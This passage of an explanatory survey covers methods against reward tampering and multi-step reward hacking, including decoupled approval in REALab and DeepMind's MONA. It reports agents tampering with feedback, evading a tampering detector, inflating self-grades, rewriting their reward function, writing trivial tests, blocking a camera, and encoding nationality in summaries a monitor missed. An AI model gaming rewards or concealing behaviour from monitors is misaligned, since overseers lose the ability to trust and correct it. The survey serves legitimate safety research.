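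Drawing the action and the query independently is not enough to make this safe. The draws are independent at each step, but both depend on the policy, which changes during training. When the agent favours tampering, it both tampers more and asks about tampering more, so it receives most of its ratings of tampering while ratings are inflated. Uesato and colleagues identify this as confounding, where a common cause makes two things appear together although neither affects the other.

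Suppose the agent tampers with probability 0.9 during half of its training and 0.1 during the other half. The ratings from the example above then give the following averages.

| Query | When tampering is 90% likely | When tampering is 10% likely | Average of all ratings | Average with equal weight for each half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 10 | 2 | 2.8 | 6 |
| Tampering | 9 | 1 | 8.2 | 5 |

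Working is rated 1 higher than tampering in both halves of training. But 90 percent of the ratings of working come from the half with low ratings, and 90 percent of the ratings of tampering come from the half with high ratings. If the agent averages all the ratings together, tampering looks much better.

The correction makes each update larger when the query was unlikely:

$$\alpha = \frac{\alpha_{\text{init}}}{M(s)\,\pi_K(k \mid s)}.$$

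Here $M(s)$ is the number of visits to the state so far, $\pi_K(k \mid s)$ is the probability of asking about $k$, and $\alpha_{\text{init}}$ is a small constant. This correction, known as importance sampling, gives rare queries more weight, which restores the comparison in the last column of the table. The policy-gradient algorithm doesn't need a separate correction because the gradient of a log probability already includes division by that probability.

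With the correction, the difference between the estimates for any two actions converges to the difference between their true approval ratings. The estimates may be too high or too low, but their ranking is right. In 98 of 100 runs of the example with random starting values, the corrected agent favoured working for more than 80 percent of the steps. The uncorrected agent did so in 15 runs, and the coupled Q-learning agent in none. The uncorrected agent could do well if it started out unlikely to tamper, but otherwise it tended to get stuck. Whenever its estimate for working rose above its estimate for tampering, it switched to working, the ratings lost their boost of 10, and the estimate for working fell again.

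This failure also shows that the path test is not enough to predict what an agent will learn. The query has no causal effect on the corruption with or without the correction, so a diagram of a single step gives no reason to expect tampering in either case. Yet the two algorithms learn different behaviour from the same feedback, so one also has to analyse how each algorithm updates the agent.

### The Unlock Door experiment

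Uesato and colleagues then tested the method on neural networks in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the agent can physically interfere with its feedback. A program records each rating or reward as the distance between two blocks, so an agent that pushes or throws a block changes the number it receives. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later ones.

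In the Unlock Door task, the agent walks around a large room collecting small apples worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points lies behind a locked door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. The episode ends when the agent takes the large apple, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first.

The researchers trained an agent with secure access to the true rewards, then used its estimates of each action's value, instead of a human overseer's ratings, as the approval ratings for the other agents. These ratings included no special penalty for tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and recorded feedback ever differed by more than 10. This measure includes accidents, such as bumping into a block on the way to an apple, so they used the agent with secure rewards as a baseline because it had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. It exceeded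 the threshold in 6 percent of episodes.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Secure access to true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Coupled approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
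| Coupled approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |

The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered no more often than the agent with secure rewards. The coupled agent mostly collected apples, but if it came across a register, it threw a block to raise its rating and then went back to the task. It did not seek out registers, since a myopic agent gets no credit for reaching a place where it can tamper later.

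Most of the improvement appeared without decoupling, as tampering fell from 78 percent with standard reinforcement learning to 18 percent with coupled policy gradients. That comparison combines the effects of better feedback and myopic optimization, because the approval agents learned from the judgements of an agent that had already mastered the task, while the standard agent had only the rewards it read from the register. Comparing coupled with decoupled approval isolates the effect of drawing the query separately, which reduced tampering from 18 to 6 percent with policy gradients and from 26 to 12 percent with Q-learning.

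These results come from only two training runs per agent, or three for standard reinforcement learning. Each trained agent was tested on 5,000 episodes. Tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except for standard reinforcement learning, where they varied by 20. The drop from 18 to 6 percent is well outside the observed variation. The difference between returns of 13.4 and 13.7 is too small to count as an improvement.

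The detector did badly even though it had seemed accurate beforehand. The researchers trained it, a neural network, on labelled examples of tampering, and in a check on a separate agent it caught every episode with tampering. They then subtracted a penalty from the reward when the detector flagged possible tampering, and ended the episode if its confidence exceeded 50 percent. The new agent learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. In 46 percent of episodes it tampered without being stopped. Standard training still rewarded tampering, so the agent had an incentive to tamper in ways the detector missed. Uesato and colleagues suggest combining a detector with decoupled approval, which creates no such incentive but doesn't actively discourage tampering.

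In a second task, Seek-Avoid, decoupling made little difference to tampering. Standard reinforcement learning tampered in 68 percent of episodes, while coupled and decoupled policy gradients each tampered in 1 percent. The approval ratings in this task came from an agent that had learned to avoid tampering, which may have been enough to keep the coupled agents from tampering. Myopic optimization can be enough when the best route to the goal passes no opportunity to tamper. It offers less protection if a single action is something like "organize the meeting", because that action might involve many smaller steps, including some that interfere with the feedback.

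### Tampering that raises only its own rating

Everything so far depends on corruption affecting all queries in the same way, and Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real situations. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise ratings specifically for queries about themselves. For example, an assistant that persuades its user that flattery is helpful mainly raises the ratings of flattery, whereas one that puts its user in a generous mood may raise every rating.

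In the example with two actions, the average ratings depend on what exactly tampering does.

| Effect of tampering on the recorded rating | Working | Tampering | When tampering is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 to every rating | $1 + 10p$ | $10p$ | Never |
| Replaces every rating with 10 | $1 + 9p$ | $10p$ | Never, but the two tie at $p = 1$ |
| Adds 10 only to ratings of tampering | $1$ | $10p$ | When $p > 0.1$ |

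Replacing every rating with the same number, such as 10, breaks the proof's assumption, but the agent still learns to work as long as it sometimes leaves the ratings alone. If it always tampers, it learns nothing because all the ratings are identical.

With self-aggrandizing tampering, the average update makes tampering less likely if the agent starts out tampering with a probability below 0.1, and more likely if it starts above that. Decoupling still helps, because the agent receives the inflated rating only when it draws tampering both as its action and as its query. At $p = 0.05$ this happens once in 400 steps, whereas a coupled agent would receive the inflated rating once in 20. Uesato and colleagues hope to prove that decoupled learning remains safe with high probability when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough. They suspect that something like this explains the good results in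 REALab, where corruption does not always affect all queries equally.

The same problem arises with the user whose opinions become stronger after seeing political posts. If the recommender shows one set of posts and then asks the user to rate another, the political posts already shown will have strengthened the user's opinions, so the user rates political posts higher and apolitical ones lower. A recommender that already shows political posts often enough therefore learns to show them even more. Farquhar and colleagues warned about this dependence on the starting point.

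### An overseer who can judge untried actions

The method also assumes that the overseer's approval is accurate. The proofs show that the agent learns to take the actions with the highest true approval, which is useful only if those actions are good. Some critics think optimizing approval is unsafe even if the ratings are secure.

Decoupling makes the overseer's job harder. An overseer who rates the action the agent took can watch what happens next, but with decoupling the overseer usually has to imagine the results of an action the agent didn't take. This would be very difficult for small movements of a robot's motors and easier for choices such as where the robot should go. Uesato and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help the overseer make these judgements.

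The overseer's ratings also have to reflect the size of possible harms. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and all others 0, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying, so he crosses. Hugh should instead give a very low rating to crossing a bridge that collapses and only a small penalty for unnecessary caution.

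Ratings should also take the agent's abilities into account. In the REALab experiments, the ratings approximated an action's value assuming the agent acted optimally afterwards. An overseer using this standard might approve of a risky shortcut that only an expert could complete. The rating should instead reflect what this agent would do next, but then the overseer would have to keep revising the standard as the agent improved.

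People could not have supplied the ratings for Unlock Door, since the agents trained for about 100 million steps. Uesato and colleagues cite earlier systems that learned Atari Bowling and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but none of those systems used decoupled queries.

### From tables to neural networks

The proof that Q-learning converges assumes a separate estimate for each action in each state. For policy gradients, the tampering term cancels out of the average update for any policy, including a neural network, but this doesn't guarantee that the network reaches the best policy. Decoupled approval removes the reward for tampering during training, but a network generalizes across situations, so it could still tamper because of something it learned elsewhere.

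A 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues shows that this can happen with language models. They trained models on a series of tasks, each easier to game than the last, then tested them on a task where the model could rewrite its own reward function. Some models did so without having trained on that task. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that this happened in less than 1 percent of cases, and that it still happened after models were trained not to game the earlier tasks and after they were trained to be harmless. The review also cautions that such a series of tasks may not arise in ordinary training.

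### Tests on language models

REALab dates from 2020, and its agents' only task was to collect apples. Nobody seems to have published a test of the two-draw method on a language model since then, though some recent experiments are relevant to parts of it.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to answer a question and then grade their own answer. In one condition, the model's grade was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an external measure of accuracy. The tasks were arithmetic, judging whether a film review was positive, and writing one-sentence summaries of news articles.

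When the grade was the reward, the models learned to give themselves high grades. On summaries, the average grade exceeded measured accuracy by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was about 0.55 when the grade had no effect on the reward, so the models were overconfident even without an incentive. When they judged film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the gap was only about 0.20 with the incentive and close to zero or negative without it. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task and exploit its feedback at the same time.

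Africa and Ting describe the external reward as decoupled, but in a different sense from Uesato and colleagues. They used a measure that the model could not affect. The method of Uesato and colleagues is for cases where no such measure exists and any source of feedback may be open to tampering. Africa and Ting's experiment is therefore stronger evidence that models exploit feedback they control than that decoupled approval prevents it.

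Another recent result suggests that drawing the query separately may not be enough. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) rebuilds small grid puzzles as text and, like REALab, separates the reward the agent observes from a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Reinforcement learning did not stop the models from exploiting the observed reward. Models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters settled on a strategy that earned some reward before they had ever tried the safe one, and prompting them to explore more did not help. Decoupled approval could have the same problem. It draws queries from the agent's own policy, so the overseer would almost never get to approve the safe action if the policy rarely proposed it.

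A language model's output can also influence the person who rates it. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) examines training on human preferences, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Because the model writes the answers being compared, it can influence its own training data. A comparison records which answer a person preferred but not why, so training can amplify an undesired feature of the preferred answers.

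Asking the overseer to rate a different answer from the one the model gives its user would not solve this, because the overseer has to read an answer to rate it. If reading an answer that tampers adds 10 to its rating, that answer beats an honest one by 10 to 1, however rarely the model produces it. Decoupling is better suited to actions that do damage only when carried out. For example, an overseer can read a proposed command to edit the grading program and give it a low rating without anyone running it.

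## Training language-model agents on approval of single steps

The apple-collecting experiments could not separate the effect of myopic optimization from that of better feedback. *MONA* separates the two effects by comparing language-model agents that receive the same rewards. Only one agent's training credits each action with the rewards of later steps.

A Google DeepMind team led by Sebastian Farquhar, who had also led the work on path-specific objectives, published myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) in January 2025. The method addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. The team calls a hack multi-step if it needs at least two steps, none of which is enough on its own. Such hacks can be hard to spot because each step may look harmless and an early step may disable the check on a later one.

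### Replacing later rewards with a forecast

At step $i$ of a task with $T$ steps, ordinary reinforcement learning values an action by its immediate reward plus the rewards the agent expects afterwards:

$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\Big].$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. MONA removes the whole sum and puts an overseer's rating in its place:

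$$r_i^I + r_i^A.$$

Here $r_i^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r_i^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. For example, an agent booking a trip might get approval for comparing train times before it buys a ticket. The agent learns to compare times because the overseer expects this to help, and the price it pays for the ticket does not affect what it learns about comparing them.

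A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, such as a user's reply or a web page. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of single replies therefore already resembles MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning differs more from MONA on long tasks, where it can reward everything that led to a good final result.

The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another AI model. The researchers suggest that an overseer could even commission a research project to assess a single action, as long as the rating doesn't depend on what happened after the agent took that action.

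### Which incentives disappear

The paper's Theorem 3.1 applies the path test to both objectives. Let $s_i$ be the state that action $a_i$ immediately produces. An ordinary agent's utility includes every later reward, so it can have control incentives all along the path

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to s_j \to r_j.$$

With MONA, the utility of $a_i$ consists only of $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$. Paths run from the action through $s_i$ to both, so the agent can have an incentive to control $s_i$, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$. The action still affects all later states, but no arrow leads from those states to $r_i^I$ or $r_i^A$, so the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards.

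The agent therefore gains nothing by preparing a hack that would earn reward later, but it still gains by making its current action look good to the overseer.

MONA resembles a path-specific objective that treats everything after the next state as delicate. The designer uses the overseer's forecast instead of simulating what that future would have been under a default action. The MONA researchers regard the recommender that Everitt and colleagues proposed, which earns reward for predicted clicks, as a special case of MONA with no reward from the environment.

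### Writing tests and then code

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, solved small programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the expected output. It then wrote a program and earned a reward based on the share of its tests the program passed, with a small penalty for long programs. A fixed copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but ignored whether they covered the problem well.

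This makes a two-step hack possible. Suppose thorough tests and trivial ones both get full marks, worth 0.1 in this task, and the model's program passes 70 percent of thorough tests but all the trivial ones. If we leave out the length penalty, the two kinds of training assign the tests the following values.

| Tests | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 | 0.1 |
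| Trivial | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | 0.1 |

The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to write trivial tests. After about 500 training steps, it answered a list-sorting problem by writing the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then writing a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. It earned less training reward but did better on high-quality tests that neither agent saw. The researchers ran each method ten times and confirmed that the MONA agents had also tried the hack during training but had not learned to prefer it.

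As the table shows, MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer thorough tests either. Their quality probably depended on what the model already tended to write, so a different model might have written worse ones. The experiment was also somewhat artificial, because the researchers told Gemini to act as a bad programmer. It was already so good at such problems that they wanted to leave room for training to improve it.

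### Loan decisions with nationality off limits

In the second experiment, the same model had to decide on loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. It first summarized each application, leaving out nationality, and then accepted or rejected the application based only on the summary. Another copy of the model read each summary and penalized any direct or indirect mention of nationality.

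The researchers generated the applications so that breaking the rule would pay. They marked an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed 30 percent of these labels at random. Finally, they made every applicant labelled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labelled "reject" English. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so an agent that used only income and expenses could average at most

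$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4,$$

while an agent that knew the nationality could average 1.

The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4, although the monitor rarely found nationality mentioned in its summaries. To test whether nationality was responsible, the researchers changed only that word in the original applications and ran the agent again. Its performance fell sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality, and its summaries were conveying it in a way the monitor missed. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. It received the same rewards as the ordinary agent, but its summaries got no credit for the decisions that followed.

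The penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still relied on nationality without mentioning it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. Removing the monitor's penalty might therefore not make such an agent's reasoning more open.

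### Blocking the camera

The two language tasks have only two steps each. To study longer hacks, the researchers used a grid of 16 squares with two boxes, and a hole in one corner. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers want it to push in only one box. The episode ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole.

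If the honest way takes 5 steps and the hack takes 15, the honest way earns $1 - 0.05 = 0.95$ and the hack earns $2 - 0.15 = 1.85$, so an ordinary agent blocks the camera. The approval in this experiment came from an agent that had learned the task with the correct reward, which subtracts a point for the second box. The approval for each state is the return that agent would go on to earn from there. A first step towards the hole then scores $-0.01 + 0.96 = 0.95$. A step in the wrong direction, which leaves 6 steps to go, scores $-0.01 + 0.94 = 0.93$. The MONA agent steps towards the hole because the approval never includes a reward for the second box.

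Designers would rarely have such a good overseer, so the researchers added random errors to the approval and varied the number of later steps whose rewards the agent counted. Counting only the present step prevented the hack, but with poor approval the agent often failed to do the task. Counting a few more steps could make up for poor approval without bringing back the hack, but counting many more brought it back. In a version where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, the hack took longer to set up, so the agent could safely count more steps. Designers of a real system would not know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

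Looking further ahead does not always make an agent better at its task or more likely to hack. In a small example from the paper, an agent that considers one step earns a return of 91, while one that considers two steps earns −91, because the path that looks best over two steps turns out badly later. A short-sighted agent can also carry out a long hack by accident if every step towards it happens to look good. The researchers therefore could not prove that MONA rules out any class of hacks, but they consider an agent that finds a hack by accident much less dangerous than one that searches for it.

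MONA could also have worked in the grid merely by keeping the agent from discovering the hack. To test this, the researchers started training from a neural network that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed this behavior in about as many steps as it took to teach the task from scratch.

Another experiment was inconclusive. Two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each could afford to bid higher in exactly half of them. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to keep them competing. But the agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning tried various ways of colluding and then went back to competing, so MONA had no lasting hack to prevent.

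### When approval depends on outcomes

An overseer's forecasts may be poor, but replacing them with the observed results of an action brought the hack back in the loan task. The researchers gave each summary to a frozen model, meaning one that no longer learns, let it make the decision, and used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. Although the agent still optimized a single step, it learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to rely on nationality, and changing the nationality again changed the decisions.

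The path test explains why. The approval now depends on the frozen model's decision, which depends on the summary:

$$\text{summary} \to \text{frozen model's decision} \to \text{approval}.$$

The agent gains nothing by cooperating with its later self, but it can gain by steering the frozen model. Drawing the rated action separately, as in decoupled approval, would not remove this path if the rating still depended on that action's outcome.

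It also raises the question of whether the hack in the main loan experiment relied on cooperation between the two steps, since a hack that works on any decision-maker needs little. To check, the researchers gave the ordinary agent's summaries to a frozen model throughout training. The frozen model at first did nearly as well with them as the agent itself, but later the agent did much better, so the agent had learned to coordinate its summaries with its own decisions.

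The paper also shows that if the overseer's approval of each action perfectly predicts the later reward that the best possible agent would earn, MONA finds the policy with the highest total reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning would find the same policy with unlimited training. This is good if the reward is correct. But if the camera task used the faulty reward for both the immediate reward and the approval, the highest-scoring policy would block the camera, and MONA would learn to block it. The protection comes from basing approval on what the overseer understands and wants, not from predicting the recorded reward more accurately.

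The researchers therefore rank ways of giving approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The most cautious overseer approves an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. This is very restrictive, since people can often judge a plan they could not carry out. The researchers think the overseer should usually predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next.

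Consulting a stronger forecaster would let the overseer approve more ambitious plans, but it is riskier. If the overseer of the loan task used a prediction market, traders might notice that a summary conveyed nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why they expected a high reward. An overseer who finished the task in a simulator and rated the action by the result could also complete a hack without noticing, and the agent would have a reason to nudge the overseer towards it. If the agent itself finished the task in the real world and the overseer passed on the final reward, MONA would be the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

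### An overseer that learns from examples

In the camera experiment, approval came from an agent that knew the correct reward. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced that agent with an overseer that had to learn from examples. Heath trained one simple classifier to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to the hack. The approval was the difference between the two predictions.

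| Agent | Blocks the camera and hacks | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from Heath's analysis of data that the DeepMind team released. Heath did not repeat the full training, so these rows confirm that the published data support the original claim but do not independently replicate it. Only the last row describes a new agent, which mostly failed to do anything useful.

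The agent's lack of hacking is only weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. An agent that seldom gets a box into the hole has little opportunity to cheat. Heath acknowledges that longer training could improve the agent, bring back the hack or do neither. The classifiers also learned from examples that showed which behaviour was a hack, whereas MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognize one.

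### Strategies the overseer cannot foresee

MONA can surpass its overseer to some extent. Suppose the approval is the expected later reward if an expert with policy $\pi$ took over after the agent's action. Then the agent chooses

$$\arg\max_a \Big( r^I(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_\pi(s')\big] \Big) = \arg\max_a Q_\pi(s,a),$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $V_\pi$ is the expert's expected reward from there, and $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking $a$ and then handing over to the expert. A standard theorem says that an agent that chooses this way at every step does at least as well as the expert. For example, a chess program that always made the move from which a particular master would do best would score at least as well as that master.

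But MONA would struggle to learn strategies whose value no overseer can see. In a 2016 game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, the program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Ordinary reinforcement learning can find such a move because it leads to wins, but a MONA overseer would probably have rated it badly.

In Go, giving up that move has no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is imperfect, a baffling strategy that earns a high reward may be a discovery or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. MONA keeps the agent from learning either kind. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a hack could do and how much a new strategy could achieve.

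A company would also find it hard to see the benefit of using MONA. MONA agents tend to earn less of the reward their designers measure, so they look worse without an independent check, like the separate tests in the coding experiment. A developer who can see an ordinary agent's hacks may prefer to correct the reward, and one who can't see them has little reason to accept a lower score. Careful comparisons of the agents in use could still reveal a benefit. Suppose an ordinary coding agent learns to leave out error checks because its programs then run faster. Its developers might attribute the resulting failures to bad luck until they noticed that a MONA agent's programs failed less often.

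### Hacks that fit into one step

MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the coding task, a program could check which test was being run and print the expected answer. The agent is rewarded in the same step in which it cheats, so it can still learn to do this under MONA. In the experiment, a penalty for long programs discouraged this hack. MONA also does not prevent a chatbot from learning to flatter its user, because the flattery is rewarded within one reply.

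The researchers argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect, and that designers should make each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately. But short steps require more ratings, and a very capable agent might do serious damage in a step that looks small.

MONA removes the reward for some attempts to escape detection. Suppose an agent learning to make money online discovers that it can send malicious software, but a scanner catches the software. Ordinary reinforcement learning may teach the agent to disguise the software, because the disguise leads to profit later. Under MONA, the agent gets no extra approval for disguising the software unless that step looks useful to the overseer. This holds even if the overseer has never thought of the trick.

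### Use since 2025

The DeepMind researchers advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA. They expected that developers could notice and correct most reward hacking at that time, and recommended improving monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some. Otherwise, they wanted to explore the method before developers needed it for much more capable systems.

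Since then, no laboratory appears to have reported using MONA in a product or testing it on a larger scale. *MONA* appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, and Google DeepMind (2025) presented it as research on keeping an AI system's long-term planning understandable to people. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), lists it among the remedies for deception that takes several steps. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that DeepMind's safety team now focuses more on putting its methods into production. They describe probes and monitoring systems that are in production, but discuss MONA only as research. They also say that most of the team's work on helping overseers is now on debate between AI systems.

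The problem may matter more as training tasks get longer. Rohin Shah, who leads the team and was the senior researcher on MONA, told 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that companies might train agents on tasks lasting "a week or a month at most". Shah expects such training to teach an agent to exploit whatever raises its score within that period, though not necessarily to pursue goals beyond it. A week of computer work involves many steps, and ordinary reinforcement learning can credit an early step for a reward that comes at the end.

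## What the agent still optimizes and what it still changes

MONA gives an agent no credit for later rewards, and a path-specific objective gives it no credit for changing a delicate state. Under both methods, the agent still fully optimizes the rest of its reward, including any parts the designers specified incorrectly.

Suppose the recommender from the earlier examples can also give its posts misleading headlines. These headlines earn 7 clicks from a user with mild opinions and leave those opinions mild, although the user regrets most of the clicks.

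| Posts | Clicks actually earned | Score with opinions held mild |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical | 5 | 5 |
| Political | 9 | 4 |
| Misleading headlines | 7 | 7 |

An ordinary recommender shows political posts, but one trained on the path-specific objective shows misleading headlines instead. Removing one way of exploiting the reward can therefore lead the agent to another, and designers who checked only the user's opinions would see an improvement.

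Farquhar and colleagues present their method as a complement to better reward design. Designers still have to write a good reward for everything outside the delicate state. In the simulated news recommender, for example, users who click become more loyal and visit more often. The researchers did not treat loyalty as delicate, because they consider it fine for a site to earn loyalty through good service. A real site could also build loyalty by being hard to stop using, and the objective would reward that just as much.

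### Plans that fool the evaluator

When an agent learns from approval, the intended path runs from its action through the overseer's judgement to the rating. Designers can't cut this path, because the agent would then have nothing to learn from. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objects that an agent who cares about high ratings will look for plans the overseer wrongly rates highly.

Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard, while the other cares about doing whatever the mother would judge to be hard work, and so gains by looking busy. Similarly, an AI that cares about an evaluator's estimate of how many diamonds a plan will produce has no reason to prefer a plan that produces real diamonds to one that only convinces the evaluator that it will.

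The agent can exploit an evaluator's mistakes without tampering with anything. The rating could be a prediction of what Albert Einstein would conclude after thinking about the plan for a long time. The agent can't influence Einstein, but it can still search for a plan that he would misjudge. Freezing the evaluator or drawing the rated action separately therefore doesn't solve this problem.

The danger grows with the number of plans the agent considers. Suppose one plan in 10,000 gets a perfect rating by mistake. An agent that considers ten plans per task will come across such a plan about once in a thousand tasks. An agent that considers 100,000 will almost certainly find one every time, and will prefer it to any correctly rated plan with a lower score. Turner accepts that an agent choosing single actions has far fewer options than one choosing whole plans, and expects little trouble of this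 kind if only a few actions are available. But if an action can be a few paragraphs of English, Turner expects a smart agent to find some that fool the overseer. In MONA's coding experiment, the agent wrote ten tests or a whole program in a single step, which already allows that much variety.

Turner would rather train an AI to care about diamonds directly. Rohin Shah, later the senior researcher on MONA, replied that this training also relies on someone's judgement. If the trainers reward a plan that puts a picture of diamonds in front of a camera, mistaking them for real ones, the AI may come to care about pictures of diamonds and pursue them as persistently as Turner's other agent pursues ratings. Shah also argued that an evaluator can make mistakes as long as the agent can't exploit them, and that a good evaluator would examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan.

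Turner answered that an AI that cares about diamonds tries to avoid mistakes in its own judgement of a plan, while one that cares about ratings looks for mistakes in its evaluator's judgement. The evaluator must withstand this search for as long as the AI runs, including after the AI becomes more intelligent. Turner was about 95 percent confident that nobody would train an evaluator secure against an agent of comparable intelligence. Shah doubted that an AI with direct goals could safely become more intelligent without similar checks, and the two did not reach agreement.

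Shah's reply shows that evaluation must still be accurate even when ratings are not the agent's goal, but it doesn't show that approval is safe, which depends on how large the evaluator's worst mistakes are compared with the real differences between plans. If true quality and rating errors vary independently and follow bell curves of equal width, on average half of the top-rated plan's lead in ratings reflects higher quality, so choosing it still helps. If a few bad plans can earn ratings far above those of any honest plan, a wide search will find them, and a high rating will be poor evidence of quality. Myopic training removes the reward for preparing a deception over several steps, but it can still reward a single answer that is persuasive and wrong.

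### Stability

A path-specific agent still changes the delicate state, because its actions keep all their real effects. The method is safe only if these side effects are usually harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call a state stable if an agent that isn't trying to influence it is unlikely to harm it.

They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays closed if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. Similarly, in computer security, a program that makes users type out a command before it deletes their work protects against accidents but not attackers, whereas a secret password protects against both. Path-specific objectives suit states that can survive accidents but not attacks.

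Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political opinions might be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and many influences pull them in different directions. A program that computes an agent's reward may also be stable if engineers can isolate it from the rest of the system. But the experiment on X gives some reason to doubt that opinions are stable. If the feed made users more conservative without gaining clicks from the change, then a feed can shift opinions even when it has no incentive to.

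Showing that a state is stable is much harder than showing that it is unstable, which takes only one example of ordinary behaviour that causes harm. By definition, some actions can easily harm a delicate state, and an agent might take one of them for an unrelated reason. Stability is therefore a matter of degree, and designers have to test it for the kinds of behaviour they expect from their agent.

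### The simulated news recommender

Farquhar and colleagues ran such a test in a simulation that Krueger and colleagues had designed, with ten types of users and ten types of articles. A table $\mathbf{W}$ gives the probability that each type of user clicks on each type of article, and a list of loyalties determines how often each type of user visits. The recommender is a small neural network that picks an article for each visitor and earns 1 point for each click. A click makes that type of user more loyal. Showing an article makes users more interested in its topic, whether or not they click.

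Each recommender learns by gradient descent to predict what its users will click on. Population-based training, which runs every ten steps, favours recommenders that have made their users more predictable, because those recommenders make more accurate predictions later. The path-specific version selects recommenders by how well they would have done if their users' preferences had stayed at the baseline.

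The researchers ran the simulation for 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds and measured how far $\mathbf{W}$ moved from its starting value. Path-specific selection slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy. Loyalties changed about as fast as before, which the researchers intended. But preferences still drifted under every method, even when the recommender picked articles at random.

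A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a user's interests in ten topics add up to 1, with 0.2 for the favourite topic and the rest spread evenly over the other nine. Each time the site shows a topic, the user's interest in it rises by 0.003, and all ten interests are then scaled down so that they add up to 1 again. After $n$ articles, the average interest in the favourite topic is

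$$\text{favourite topic every time:}\quad 1 - \frac{0.8}{1.003^{\,n}}, \qquad\qquad \text{random topics:}\quad 0.1 + \frac{0.1}{1.003^{\,n}}.$$

Well-chosen articles narrow the user's interests. After 200 articles, interest in the favourite topic rises to 0.56 if the site shows only that topic. If the site picks topics at random, the user's interests even out, and interest in the favourite topic falls to about 0.155.

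Suppose a path-specific objective scores the recommender using the user's original interests. The favourite topic still scores highest, at 0.2 against about 0.09 for each of the others, so the recommender shows it every time and the user's interest in it rises to 0.56. A recommender trying to narrow the user's interests would do the same. The objective changes what the recommender does only when changing the user requires a choice that would be worse apart from its effect on the user, as with the panda posts.

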